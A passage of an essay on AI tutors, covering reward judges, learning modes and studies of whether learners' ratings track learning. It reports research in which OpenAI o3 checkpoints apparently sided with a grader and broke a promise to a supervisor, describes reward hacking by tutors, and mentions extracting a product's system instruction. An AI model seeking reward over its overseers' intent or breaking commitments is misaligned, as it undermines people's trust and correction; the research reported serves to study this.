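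He and colleagues also trained a version without the veto. On one set of cases, it scored 8.30 out of 10 for teaching strategy, almost the same as the full version's 8.33, but only 6.92 for medical professionalism and safety, compared with 8.26. The teaching score alone would not have shown this difference.

The repaired tutor also did well with judges who had no part in its training. Three experts in medical education read 100 conversations and gave it an average of 8.73, against 8.41 for OpenAI's o3, and 200 medical students gave it the highest average rating of the models they tried. The tutor therefore probably learned more than the quirks of its training judge. But the experts and students were still rating the tutor rather than measuring what students learned, and He and colleagues say that only longer trials could show durable learning.

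Announcing the diagnosis and going along with a dangerous suggestion are easy to see in a transcript. He and his colleagues had noticed these failures, so they could write rules against them. A tutor that asked impressive questions at the wrong moments would be much harder to catch.

### Limiting the tutor instead of improving the judge

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, propose to restrict what a tutor may do, so that less depends on the reward. Their system is not a chat assistant. It chooses which concept a student should work on next, using an estimate between 0 and 1 of how well the student has mastered each concept. It may present concept v only if

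mastery(u) ≥ θ for every prerequisite u of v

where θ is a fixed threshold, 0.7 in the main experiments. The system gives every other concept a probability of zero, so even a large reward can't make it skip ahead. Among the permitted concepts, it tries to keep students active. Further limits discourage it from choosing tasks that demand little thought or that keep students busy without improving their mastery.

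Under this rule, the system could not give the pupil two-step equations like 3x + 7 = 22 before she had mastered one-step ones. But a chat tutor that followed the rule could still tell her that x = 5, because the rule governs the choice of topic and not the help she gets with it. The rule also depends on an estimate of her mastery, which is a proxy. If she copies the right answers, a system that estimates mastery from right answers will let her move on too early.

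Olukola and Rahimi tested the system in simulations rather than with students. The simulations were based on records from two platforms for learning mathematics, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and the Chinese platform behind the XES3G5M dataset. Estimated mastery rose 18.3 per cent more than with an unrestricted system in the Junyi simulation and 54.0 per cent more in the XES3G5M simulation.

In the second simulation, the unrestricted system's results match those from an entirely artificial environment on all five measures reported for both, to the precision given. This is odd because one environment supposedly had 14 concepts and the other 15. The student records may therefore have contributed little to these results.

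Olukola and Rahimi also counted how often real students on the two platforms answered correctly without any rise in their recorded mastery. This happened in 26.5 per cent of the Junyi interactions they analysed and 3.1 per cent of those from XES3G5M. They call this reward hacking and conclude that it already occurs in deployed systems.

The count does not support that conclusion. Reward hacking requires a system that optimises a proxy, and Olukola and Rahimi don't show that either platform chose its exercises to maximise correct answers. Ordinary practice produces the same pattern. If a platform moves a pupil up a level after four correct answers, the first three would count as reward hacking. A pupil already at the top level cannot move up, so all of her correct answers would count.

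The difference between the platforms may not mean much either. Olukola and Rahimi used Junyi's own record of when students moved up, but for XES3G5M they estimated mastery from whether students' answers were correct. A correct answer would therefore normally raise the estimate, which could explain much of the gap they attribute to differences between the students. A better sign of trouble would be a student who answers correctly with help and then fails a similar problem without it, but their figures don't separate such cases from normal practice.

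### Learning what the grader wants

A model can drift towards its judge's preferences without any concept of a judge. It could also work out what the judge rewards and aim for that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call "reward-seeking". This is difficult to detect because, as long as the judge rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts just like one that does what its developers intended.

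The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished by any means. If the copies behave differently, that shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

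They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

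The same trend appeared in trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in computer code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. Their choices among users, leadership and the law changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

A reward-seeking tutor model would ask good questions because it expects a grader to reward them. It would do well in an evaluation like LearnLM's, where experts compare transcripts, but might behave differently with a pupil if it concluded that nobody was grading. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training may not eliminate reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences keeps earning high rewards.

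Their evidence bears only indirectly on tutoring. The o3 versions came from partway through training, almost all the tests involved code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested. The evaluations of LearnLM and EDUARDO could not show whether those tutors seek reward in this way, because the researchers did not vary what the tutors believed about how they would be graded.

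### Why the new judges might still be better

Some proxies are much harder to exploit than others, a difference the sceptics' argument ignores. A pupil who has just written 3x = 29 may enjoy hearing that it is good work, but a teacher who reads the conversation afterwards has no such stake in the praise. She may overvalue questions or favour tutors who teach as she does, but these are different errors from the pupil's. A test of unaided skill is even harder to exploit, because a tutor's charm won't help the pupil solve 5x + 4 = 39.

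In the LearnLM evaluations, experts who read the conversations favoured LearnLM more clearly than the role-players did. This gives the first part of the reply some support, though the difference has other possible explanations. But a judge with no stake in flattery can still be unreliable. Well-written falsehoods fooled some of the paid raters in the study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, and EduFrameTrap suggests that it can be just as hard to recognise when a tutor is tactfully backing down. Teachers who know the subject well have an advantage, but they can still mistake a confident manner or a steady stream of questions for good teaching.

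The evidence on tests is also mixed. Praise alone earns nothing in EDUARDO's post-test, but the test on its own did not stop the tutor from handing over solutions. A delayed test of real pupils would leave much less room for this, because it would measure something close to the aim itself. The tutor could still focus too narrowly on the kinds of problem in the test. None of the tutors described so far learned from such a test.

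In the meantime, developers can combine judges that make different mistakes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes StitchCUDA, a system that rewards code both for meeting a rubric and for running correctly. Code that meets the rubric only superficially gains nothing overall if it doesn't work. EDUARDO's reward combines a judge and a test on the same principle.

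Adding a second language model with the same rubric may help less than adding a different kind of measure. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as their strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. A teacher's reading of a lesson and a pupil's work a week later have less in common, so a trick that fools the teacher is less likely to also raise the pupil's mark.

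## The case for leaving the choice to the user

Training on teachers' ratings or students' test results lets someone other than the user decide how much help is good for her. Defenders of user choice think an assistant should teach people who ask to learn and give answers to people who ask for them.

Supporters of leaving the choice to the user argue first that most users have not come to be taught. Someone who wants a Portuguese letter from her landlord translated has usually already decided that she does not need to be good at Portuguese. Nobody has time to master everything, and adults normally decide for themselves what is worth learning. An assistant that overrode such decisions for the user's own good would be paternalistic, and often wrong, because it knows much less about her life than she does.

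Anthropic and OpenAI use similar language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls for help that treats people "as intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It also says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe one. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it wants its models to follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

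### Four hard cases

A nurse has an order for 150 mg of a drug that comes at 50 mg per millilitre. She works out that she needs 3 ml and asks an assistant to check. If the assistant asked how she got 3, it would waste her time and deny her the second opinion she wanted. It should give the figure, with working short enough for her to verify. But a nursing student revising for an exam could type the same words, and being asked how she got 3 might help her learn.

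A programmer has a release due at five o'clock and an error in a library she has barely used. *Claude's Constitution* describes a similar case, in which a user says her boss will fire her unless she fixes her code. It suggests that Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it, but it doesn't suggest giving her a lesson instead of the fix. If the programmer will use the library every day, though, she misses a chance to learn a little more about it each time she hands the work over.

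Autonomy is a weaker argument in the case of the pupil solving 3x + 7 = 22 for homework due in the morning, because she is a child and her teacher set the exercise to find out what she can do. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's decisions about "things within their own life and purview", and homework is only partly within a pupil's purview. Still, the assistant can't tell whether this is the first equation she has tried or the tenth, or whether the user is a parent checking her answers.

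In the last case, a user says she wants to learn how to solve equations, and three messages later she asks for the answer. She made both requests herself, so letting the user choose doesn't settle which one to follow. She may have changed her mind, she may be stuck and need to see one worked example before she can go on, or she may just want to finish because it is late.

### Learning modes

In 2025 three companies dealt with the problem by adding a setting that users can turn on or off. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's study mode in July. OpenAI says users turn it on by selecting "Study and learn" from the tools menu, and they can turn it off mid-conversation, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.

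Study mode began as a system instruction given to the ordinary model. OpenAI wrote the instruction with teachers and other specialists to encourage active participation, manage cognitive load, develop metacognition, foster curiosity and provide useful feedback. The first four are almost the same as four of the five principles behind LearnLM. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* that he got the model to output its instruction, and that different approaches produced the same text.

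OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says that the company chose to use an instruction so that it could learn quickly from students' feedback, and accepted that this would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Defenders of user choice would welcome this if it made the models teach more reliably when asked, but would worry if it made them teach more often without being asked.

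Google followed OpenAI eight days later with Guided Learning, which Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes as a toggle in the box where users type. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) shows ordinary Gemini supplying the information for a physics homework problem at once, while Guided Learning starts to break the same problem into steps. The Decoder's *Guided Learning in Gemini uses questions and explanations to deepen understanding* notes that teachers can put links to the mode in Google Classroom, the company's service for schools. Students can still easily switch back to direct answers, according to McKay's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*.

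Guided Learning relies on training as well as on the toggle. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* says that LearnLM powers it. Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, updated in July 2026, describes LearnLM as "built from the ground up with teaching in mind". This overstates how much LearnLM differs from Gemini, because LearnLM is a version of Gemini that still needs an instruction to teach. The toggle saves the pupil from writing one. Google had found that people wanted help with understanding but "didn't want to have to be prompt engineers to get it".

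Anthropic introduced Claude's learning mode in April 2025 for universities that subscribed to Claude for Education, and later opened it to everyone. Users choose "Learning" from a menu of styles, and Claude then tries to guide them to their own solution (Engadget, *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*). The mode works by changing Claude's system prompts (Particle.news, *Anthropic Expands Claude’s Socratic Learning Mode to All Users and Developers*). In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a learning mode pauses and leaves parts of the program for the user to write.

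| Mode | How to switch it on | What makes the model teach | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's study mode | "Study and learn" in the tools menu | A system instruction | Switch it off, even mid-conversation |
| Gemini's Guided Learning | A toggle in the prompt box | LearnLM's training, called up by the toggle | Switch back to direct answers |
| Claude's learning mode | "Learning" in the style menu | A system instruction | Choose another style |

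Developers can easily build such a mode with a system instruction, and the *TutorMoments* tests suggest that the result need not be poor. But nothing in any of the three modes stops a pupil who wants to leave.

It matters, then, how many people turn these modes on and how many turn them off when homework is due. Published figures are scarce. The testimonials OpenAI printed come from college students who had tried study mode and liked it, including one who worked with it for three hours, so they are weak evidence about other students. Pupils have made little use of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, even when their schools provided it. The University of Pittsburgh recommends Claude's learning mode to its students but warns them that it takes longer than getting a quick answer, which will put many of them off.

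### What the companies say about reliance

A setting that users can switch on works for people who know what they want and say so. For everyone else, the company has to decide what the model does by default. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both reject the simplest policy of doing whatever pleases the user at that moment.

In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec to make "human agency" one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A pupil who can solve her own equations has gained some of that ability. But she also exercises it when she decides to spend the evening on something else, and the definition alone doesn't rank one above the other.

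The Spec addresses the tension directly in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For instance, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that she might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

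This suggests that when the pupil who said she wanted to learn asks for an answer, the assistant might remind her of that aim and offer a hint, then give the answer if she asks again. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so she could also tell the assistant to stop reminding her.

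Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example has some of this weakness, because most people can imagine regretting such an email by the next morning, but few will ever know whether they should have worked out a particular equation for themselves.

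Anthropic's constitution lists what a model should attend to when it helps someone, including her immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing. By wellbeing, Amanda Askell and colleagues mean her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and they want the model to care about it without being paternalistic. Askell, one of the two lead authors, made the same point in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic."

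The constitution discusses dependence more explicitly than the quoted passages of the Spec do. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Their example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. They want Claude to treat the request differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills.

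Anthropic writes that products built to capture attention can fail the people who use them. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not from compulsion. OpenAI made a comparable promise in August 2025. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It added that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. That measure would count a pupil who comes back every night for the answers as a success.

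These documents describe aims. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Reliance that a person would endorse

The constitution's test is whether the user would endorse her reliance if she considered it calmly and knew the relevant facts. It handles the easy cases well. The nurse would endorse the second check, and hardly anyone who has a letter translated would later wish for a language lesson. If one in fifty did, an assistant that always offered a lesson would annoy the other forty-nine. A student who has said she is preparing for an exam she will take without AI would probably not endorse having the assistant do all her practice problems.

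The test is harder to apply when the pupil's judgment depends on when she reflects. She may be grateful at bedtime for being given the answer x = 5, regret it in the exam, and be grateful again ten years later in a job that never involves algebra. Askell and colleagues give weight to long-term flourishing, but that isn't enough for a model to determine which of these moments should count.

A programmer might endorse each of two hundred requests for code, because each one saved her an hour she needed, but she would not have endorsed the cumulative result if by the end of the year she could no longer debug her own program. An assistant that has access to only one conversation at a time has no good point at which to object. One that remembers all two hundred could mention the pattern, though some users would find that intrusive.

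Reflection is useful only if the user knows what she is giving up, and a pupil who has never learned a method can't easily judge what it would be worth to her. The assistant has to guess for her from a few lines of text. If it wrongly guesses that she needs only the answer, it leaves her dependent, and if it wrongly guesses that she would value learning the method, it gives her the lecture that both companies say they want to avoid.

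A firm rule would be more predictable, but Askell and colleagues think that training a model on even a narrow rule can change its wider character. Their example is a model taught always to recommend professional help, which might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to make everyone do their own work might likewise learn that users' requests matter little.

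### Programmers who could choose

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when adults are free to use an assistant as they like. The 52 participants in their main experiment were mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Participants had to write two small programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would produce a correct solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone that a quiz would follow, but encouraged them to work quickly.

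People who had worked without AI averaged 67 per cent on the quiz, and those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill needed to check AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants spent so long writing questions to the assistant, in a few cases up to 11 minutes, that they lost the time they might have saved.

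Results differed greatly within the AI group, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most participants by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | Below 40% |
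| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The last group ran into many errors and resolved them without the assistant, yet they were the second fastest of the six groups, behind the people who had delegated everything. They learned roughly as much as the people without AI while giving up little speed, using an ordinary assistant with no learning mode. This is good evidence that users can decide for themselves. Two other people had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions. Their results also suggest that getting a full solution need not prevent learning, though two people are too few to rely on.

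But half of the people in the table used the assistant in ways associated with low scores, even though they knew a quiz was coming. The instruction to hurry may have pushed them to do so, as a deadline would at work. Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a pattern of use, so the people who asked about concepts may have scored better partly because they were more capable or more curious to begin with. The quiz also came right after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

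### Choosing at the moment of temptation

The strongest objection to leaving the choice to the user is that she makes it at the worst time. A pupil asks for the answer when she is tired and has just failed to solve an equation. Even if she turned study mode on at the weekend, she can turn it off on Monday night with one click. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with a reflective side and an impulsive side fits this case, and a company that records only the click will learn what the impulsive side wanted.

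Her earlier choice doesn't necessarily reflect what she really wants. On Monday night she may know things she didn't know at the weekend, such as that she also has an essay to finish and needs to sleep. Always giving priority to the calmer, earlier decision would sometimes hold her to a plan that no longer made sense. A request made under pressure isn't necessarily a temptation either, as the nurse's request shows.

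One answer is to let users restrict themselves in advance. A user could set a learning mode for a whole course and ask for a delay before she can switch it off, or for a rule that she has to make one attempt first. Because she would have chosen the restriction herself, most of the objection that it is paternalistic would no longer apply. However, this would help only people who foresee the problem, and a pupil who just wants her homework done has no reason to sign up. For children, a parent or teacher can make the choice instead, as they already do with calculators in exams. Askell and colleagues leave room for this, because they want Claude to respect reasonable decisions by the businesses that build products on it, even if they give no reasons.

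Most people will keep the default setting, so how assistants behave by default is as important as the modes themselves. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured this behavior in *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests in which language models write the users' requests and grade the assistants' replies. One of its six parts, "Encourage Learning", checks whether an assistant helps the user to understand something when it could just do the work. Across the six parts, assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between companies and between parts. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values, so a high total score doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant is good at encouraging learning.

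Sturgeon and colleagues also found that models that were more capable or better at following instructions did not consistently support users' agency better. If that still holds for newer models, companies can't expect general progress alone to make models encourage learning. The benchmark also grades only the models' replies, so it doesn't measure what users learned from them.

### Competition between assistants

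A company that made teaching the default would also risk losing users to its rivals. If a pupil takes her equation to another assistant that just gives her the answer, she learns no more than she would have if the first assistant had answered. Any benefit from teaching her would have appeared weeks later, on a test whose results the company never sees.

Companies are competing hard for these users. When Google launched Guided Learning, it also offered college students a free year of its paid AI subscription, which McKay describes as matching OpenAI's push into education. A learning mode helps companies compete because it appeals to students who want to be taught, and to parents and teachers who worry about those who don't, while anyone who might otherwise leave can still get a direct answer with one click. Making the mode optional is a reasonable way to respect people's choices, but a company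 that cared only about keeping its users would have done the same.

Selling to schools changes the incentive somewhat, because a school wants its pupils to learn even if they would rather not study. It can pay for an AI tutor that holds back answers and judge it by exam results. But the school can't stop pupils from opening a free chatbot on their phones, so even a strict tutor has to be useful enough that they keep using it.

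## Do people give high ratings to the help that teaches them most?

If the pupil solving 3x + 7 = 22 gave her highest rating to whichever reply taught her most, a company could get a good teacher by training its assistant on ratings. Principles of teaching would add little, and nobody would need to test pupils a week later. Researchers were studying whether people give high ratings to the help that teaches them most long before chat assistants existed, usually by giving the same people a questionnaire and a test.

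On a questionnaire, learners can report whether they liked the help or how much they think they learned from it. These answers may differ from each other and from the learners' test results.

### Physics classes with and without the effort

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with active teaching in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week, the researchers randomly split each course between two rooms. For a class on static equilibrium, one room had a lecture and the other had active teaching. The rooms swapped methods for the next class, on fluids, so all 149 students experienced both.

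Both classes used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions, and then saw the same solution. The active class was roughly like sending the pupil (a), the full solution, after she has tried the problem instead of straight away.

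At the end of each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, a gain that would typically move a student from the middle of the group to above about 68 per cent of it. Yet their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and were keener to have all their physics courses taught that way, so a company that trained a tutor on these ratings would have taught it to lecture.

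Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook a smooth lesson for an effective one. They interviewed 17 students, of whom 15 found the active classes disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. An earlier experiment by Carpenter and colleagues found a similar illusion. People who watched a fluent lecturer on video expected to remember more than those who watched a halting one did, but the two groups recalled the same amount. Chat assistants write fluently on almost any subject, so their answers may seem clear to a pupil who could not reproduce them.

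For students who already knew more physics, the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely. Beginners, who most need a tutor, would therefore rate it least reliably.

The gap may be a different size in other settings. The instructors had prepared their lectures to be as fluent as possible, and each student was taught by each method for only one class and took the test immediately afterwards.

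### Ratings of teachers over a whole course

After a full course, students have had more time to notice whether their teacher is good. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to calculus teachers at random, so a popular teacher can't attract better students. All the students sit the same exam, and each teacher marks one question for everyone, so a teacher can't raise their own students' marks by grading generously. The students must also take later courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering.

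Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus teacher improved students' results in calculus and in the later courses. They compared these estimates with students' ratings of how effectively the teacher had helped them learn. Teachers with higher ratings tended to rank higher for calculus results (a rank correlation of +0.36) but lower for later results (−0.31, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The teacher whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings.

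Students tended to favour teachers who helped them do well on the current exam, so the ratings did contain some information. But exam results are closer to a measure of performance than of lasting learning, so replacing ratings with an immediate test may not be enough. All the teachers had seen the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some may have taught closely to it while others gave students a broader understanding. Macina and colleagues rewarded their tutor, EDUARDO, for results on a test straight after the conversation, so it could have a similar problem.

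The effects were small. A calculus teacher one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised students' results in those courses by only 0.05 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the correlation of −0.31 suggests that choosing a teacher one standard deviation more popular would lower a student's later results by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

The negative correlation is also less certain than the study's design might suggest. Carrell and West report negative correlations for all six rating questions, but only three were significant at the 5 per cent level. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a review by Uttl, White and Gonzalez, who write in its title that students' ratings of teaching and their learning "are not related". It is probably safer to expect ratings not to predict later learning than to expect good teachers to be unpopular.

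### Designs that make people think first

People may also dislike software that prompts them to think before it helps. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions but identified the right ingredient only three quarters of the time.

In the simple designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, people had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. Another group had no AI.

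| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. The more people trusted the AI or wanted to use the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

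Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, but their averages support this only weakly. Although people found the forcing designs clearly more complex, the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were small enough to be due to chance.

People had reason to prefer having the AI, because they found the right ingredient more often with it than without it. Their ratings seem to have reflected how useful it was on most meals, but not the harm it did on the rest. They made these decisions with the AI available, so the results are evidence about their performance, not about what they had learned about food.

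### Tutors built from language models

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two GPT-5 tutors in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Both had access to the course materials. The Socratic tutor answered students' requests with open questions. The other tutor first checked whether a request was clear and showed an intention to learn. If not, it suggested two better wordings and answered once the student sent an acceptable version.

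The researchers randomly assigned students to a tutor for three programming sessions over six weeks, and analysed the 66 who attended the third. The Socratic group did 0.8 standard deviations worse on the programming tasks in the first session, but was no longer behind by the second. The groups learned about equally in the first two sessions. In the third, the Socratic group's gain from pre-test to post-test was 0.72 standard deviations larger.

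That figure probably overstates the benefit. The Socratic group had started the third session 0.52 standard deviations behind, so it finished only 0.20 ahead. A group that does unusually badly on one test often does better on the next, whatever happens in between. The two tests also used partly different kinds of questions.

The students nevertheless rated the Socratic tutor about half a standard deviation lower for helping them learn, and even lower for helping them write useful prompts. Brender and colleagues suggest that the other tutor felt easier to use because students could paste in its wording. In the third session, they pasted in 17 of the 35 suggestions unchanged.

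Another possible benefit appeared only after students stopped using the tutors. For a three-week project, 52 of the students chose to use a version of the chatbot with no tutoring rules. Thirteen of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor mostly asked the chatbot questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. Project teams with more such students did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who mainly wanted debugging help. This is only a correlation, and more motivated students may have both asked better questions and understood more. If the Socratic tutor did cause some of the change, students could hardly have known that when they rated it at the end of a lesson.

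*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) studied 41 university instructors and teaching assistants. Each spent ten minutes with each of two chatbots, discussing a problem from their own classes. The Socratic chatbot asked short questions, while the "narrative" one gave long lists of suggestions. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which chatbot they preferred and what they had learned that they would use in their next class.

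More participants preferred the narrative chatbot (21 to 13), but more credited the Socratic one with what they had learned (18 to 13). Only 39 per cent gave matching answers to the two questions. Several valued the narrative chatbot for its speed, and one said of the Socratic one, "I just want it to give me the solution."

Chen and colleagues did not test anyone, so the instructors may have been wrong about which chatbot taught them more. The chatbots also ran on different models, a version of Llama 2 and ChatGPT, so the style of conversation may not explain the whole difference. The mismatch still suggests that a company would get different training data by asking "What will you do differently?" than by asking "Which did you prefer?" But people can also answer questions about learning incorrectly, as the Harvard students did.

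RLHF often relies on people choosing between two pieces of text, and two other projects studied such choices. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), students rated memory aids written by a language model and chose between pairs of them, but their ratings and choices agreed poorly with which aids helped them learn. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), users' preferences identified the more helpful of two plans for solving a task less than 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

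Some of the errors were systematic, so collecting more ratings would not have fixed them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, simple features such as brevity often predicted which plan people preferred but not which one helped.

### When liking and learning rise together

The best evidence against a general conflict comes from a near copy of the Harvard experiment. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, taught 146 second-year medical students about high blood pressure one day and reading electrocardiograms the next. Each student had one lecture and one session of teamwork on the same cases. As at Harvard, the students filled in a questionnaire about how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

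The students again learned more from the active session, by 0.27 standard deviations. This time their feeling of learning also rose, by 0.56, the same amount it had fallen at Harvard.

The medical students may have struggled less in their active session than the Harvard students did in theirs. They had worked in teams during their first year, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. The Harvard students had to work through physics problems they did not yet know how to solve. Neither experiment varied the difficulty, so this explanation is a guess.

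Even here, the ratings were a poor guide to who had learned more. Boedeker and colleagues divided the students by their first-year grades, and their estimates give these benefits of the active session over the lecture, in standard deviations:

| First-year grades | Test score | Feeling of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | +0.48 | +0.64 |
| Upper half | +0.05 | +0.48 |

Almost all the extra learning was in the lower half of the class, but students in the upper half also felt they had learned much more. A company using these ratings to decide which students should get active teaching would have seen little reason to treat the two halves differently.

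*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) found that an AI tutor that questioned adults after each mistake also raised both ratings and learning. Written explanations earned better ratings than the bare answer but didn't reliably teach people more. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) found that an active version of a statistics workshop was associated with greater knowledge and confidence but no better evaluations. Better teaching thus went with lower ratings at Harvard, higher ratings at the medical school and similar ratings in the workshop.

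Some of what students reward is sensible. According to *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), students found an AI tutor's feedback more helpful when it guided them to the next step than when it only identified their mistake. The pupil might therefore prefer (c), the hint about the "+ 7", to a bare statement that 3x = 29 is wrong, and most teachers would agree. But (a) gives her every step, including the next one, so a model trained on this preference could still become more likely to hand over solutions.

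### Telling learners about the gap

Deslauriers and colleagues tried to change students' attitudes with a 20-minute talk near the start of another physics course. The instructor explained the evidence for active teaching and warned that a fluent lecture can make students think they have learned when they haven't. At the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of students said their view of active learning had improved, and 75 per cent said the talk had helped.

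These results are encouraging for a teacher who wants students to cooperate, but they are weak evidence that the students' judgement improved. Deslauriers and colleagues describe no comparison group that took the course without the talk. Students who have heard that difficult lessons work may also rate every difficult lesson higher, including the bad ones. Similarly, an AI tutor that told students its questions were good for them might raise its ratings without teaching any better.

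How teachers run their classes may also affect how much students feel they learn. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. The title attributes part of this difference to how instructors ran their classes. The students were judging a whole course, so the gap remained after a semester, but the figures come from existing classes, not a randomised comparison.

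Longer use did not clearly solve the problem for AI tutors either. In the robotics course, the Socratic group caught up on the programming tasks by the second session, so the students could have noticed that the questions no longer slowed them down. They still gave the tutor lower ratings at the end of the course. No study described here collected repeated ratings and test results from the same learners for long enough to establish whether their judgement improves.

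Seeing their own test results might help learners more than a talk. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend an early exam so that students can gauge what they have really learned. Of their 17 interviewees, 14 said that seeing the experiment's results would change how they studied. A tutor could likewise give the pupil 5x + 4 = 39 a few days after a lesson and ask her to rate the lesson only after she has tried the problem.

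### How much weight a rating can bear

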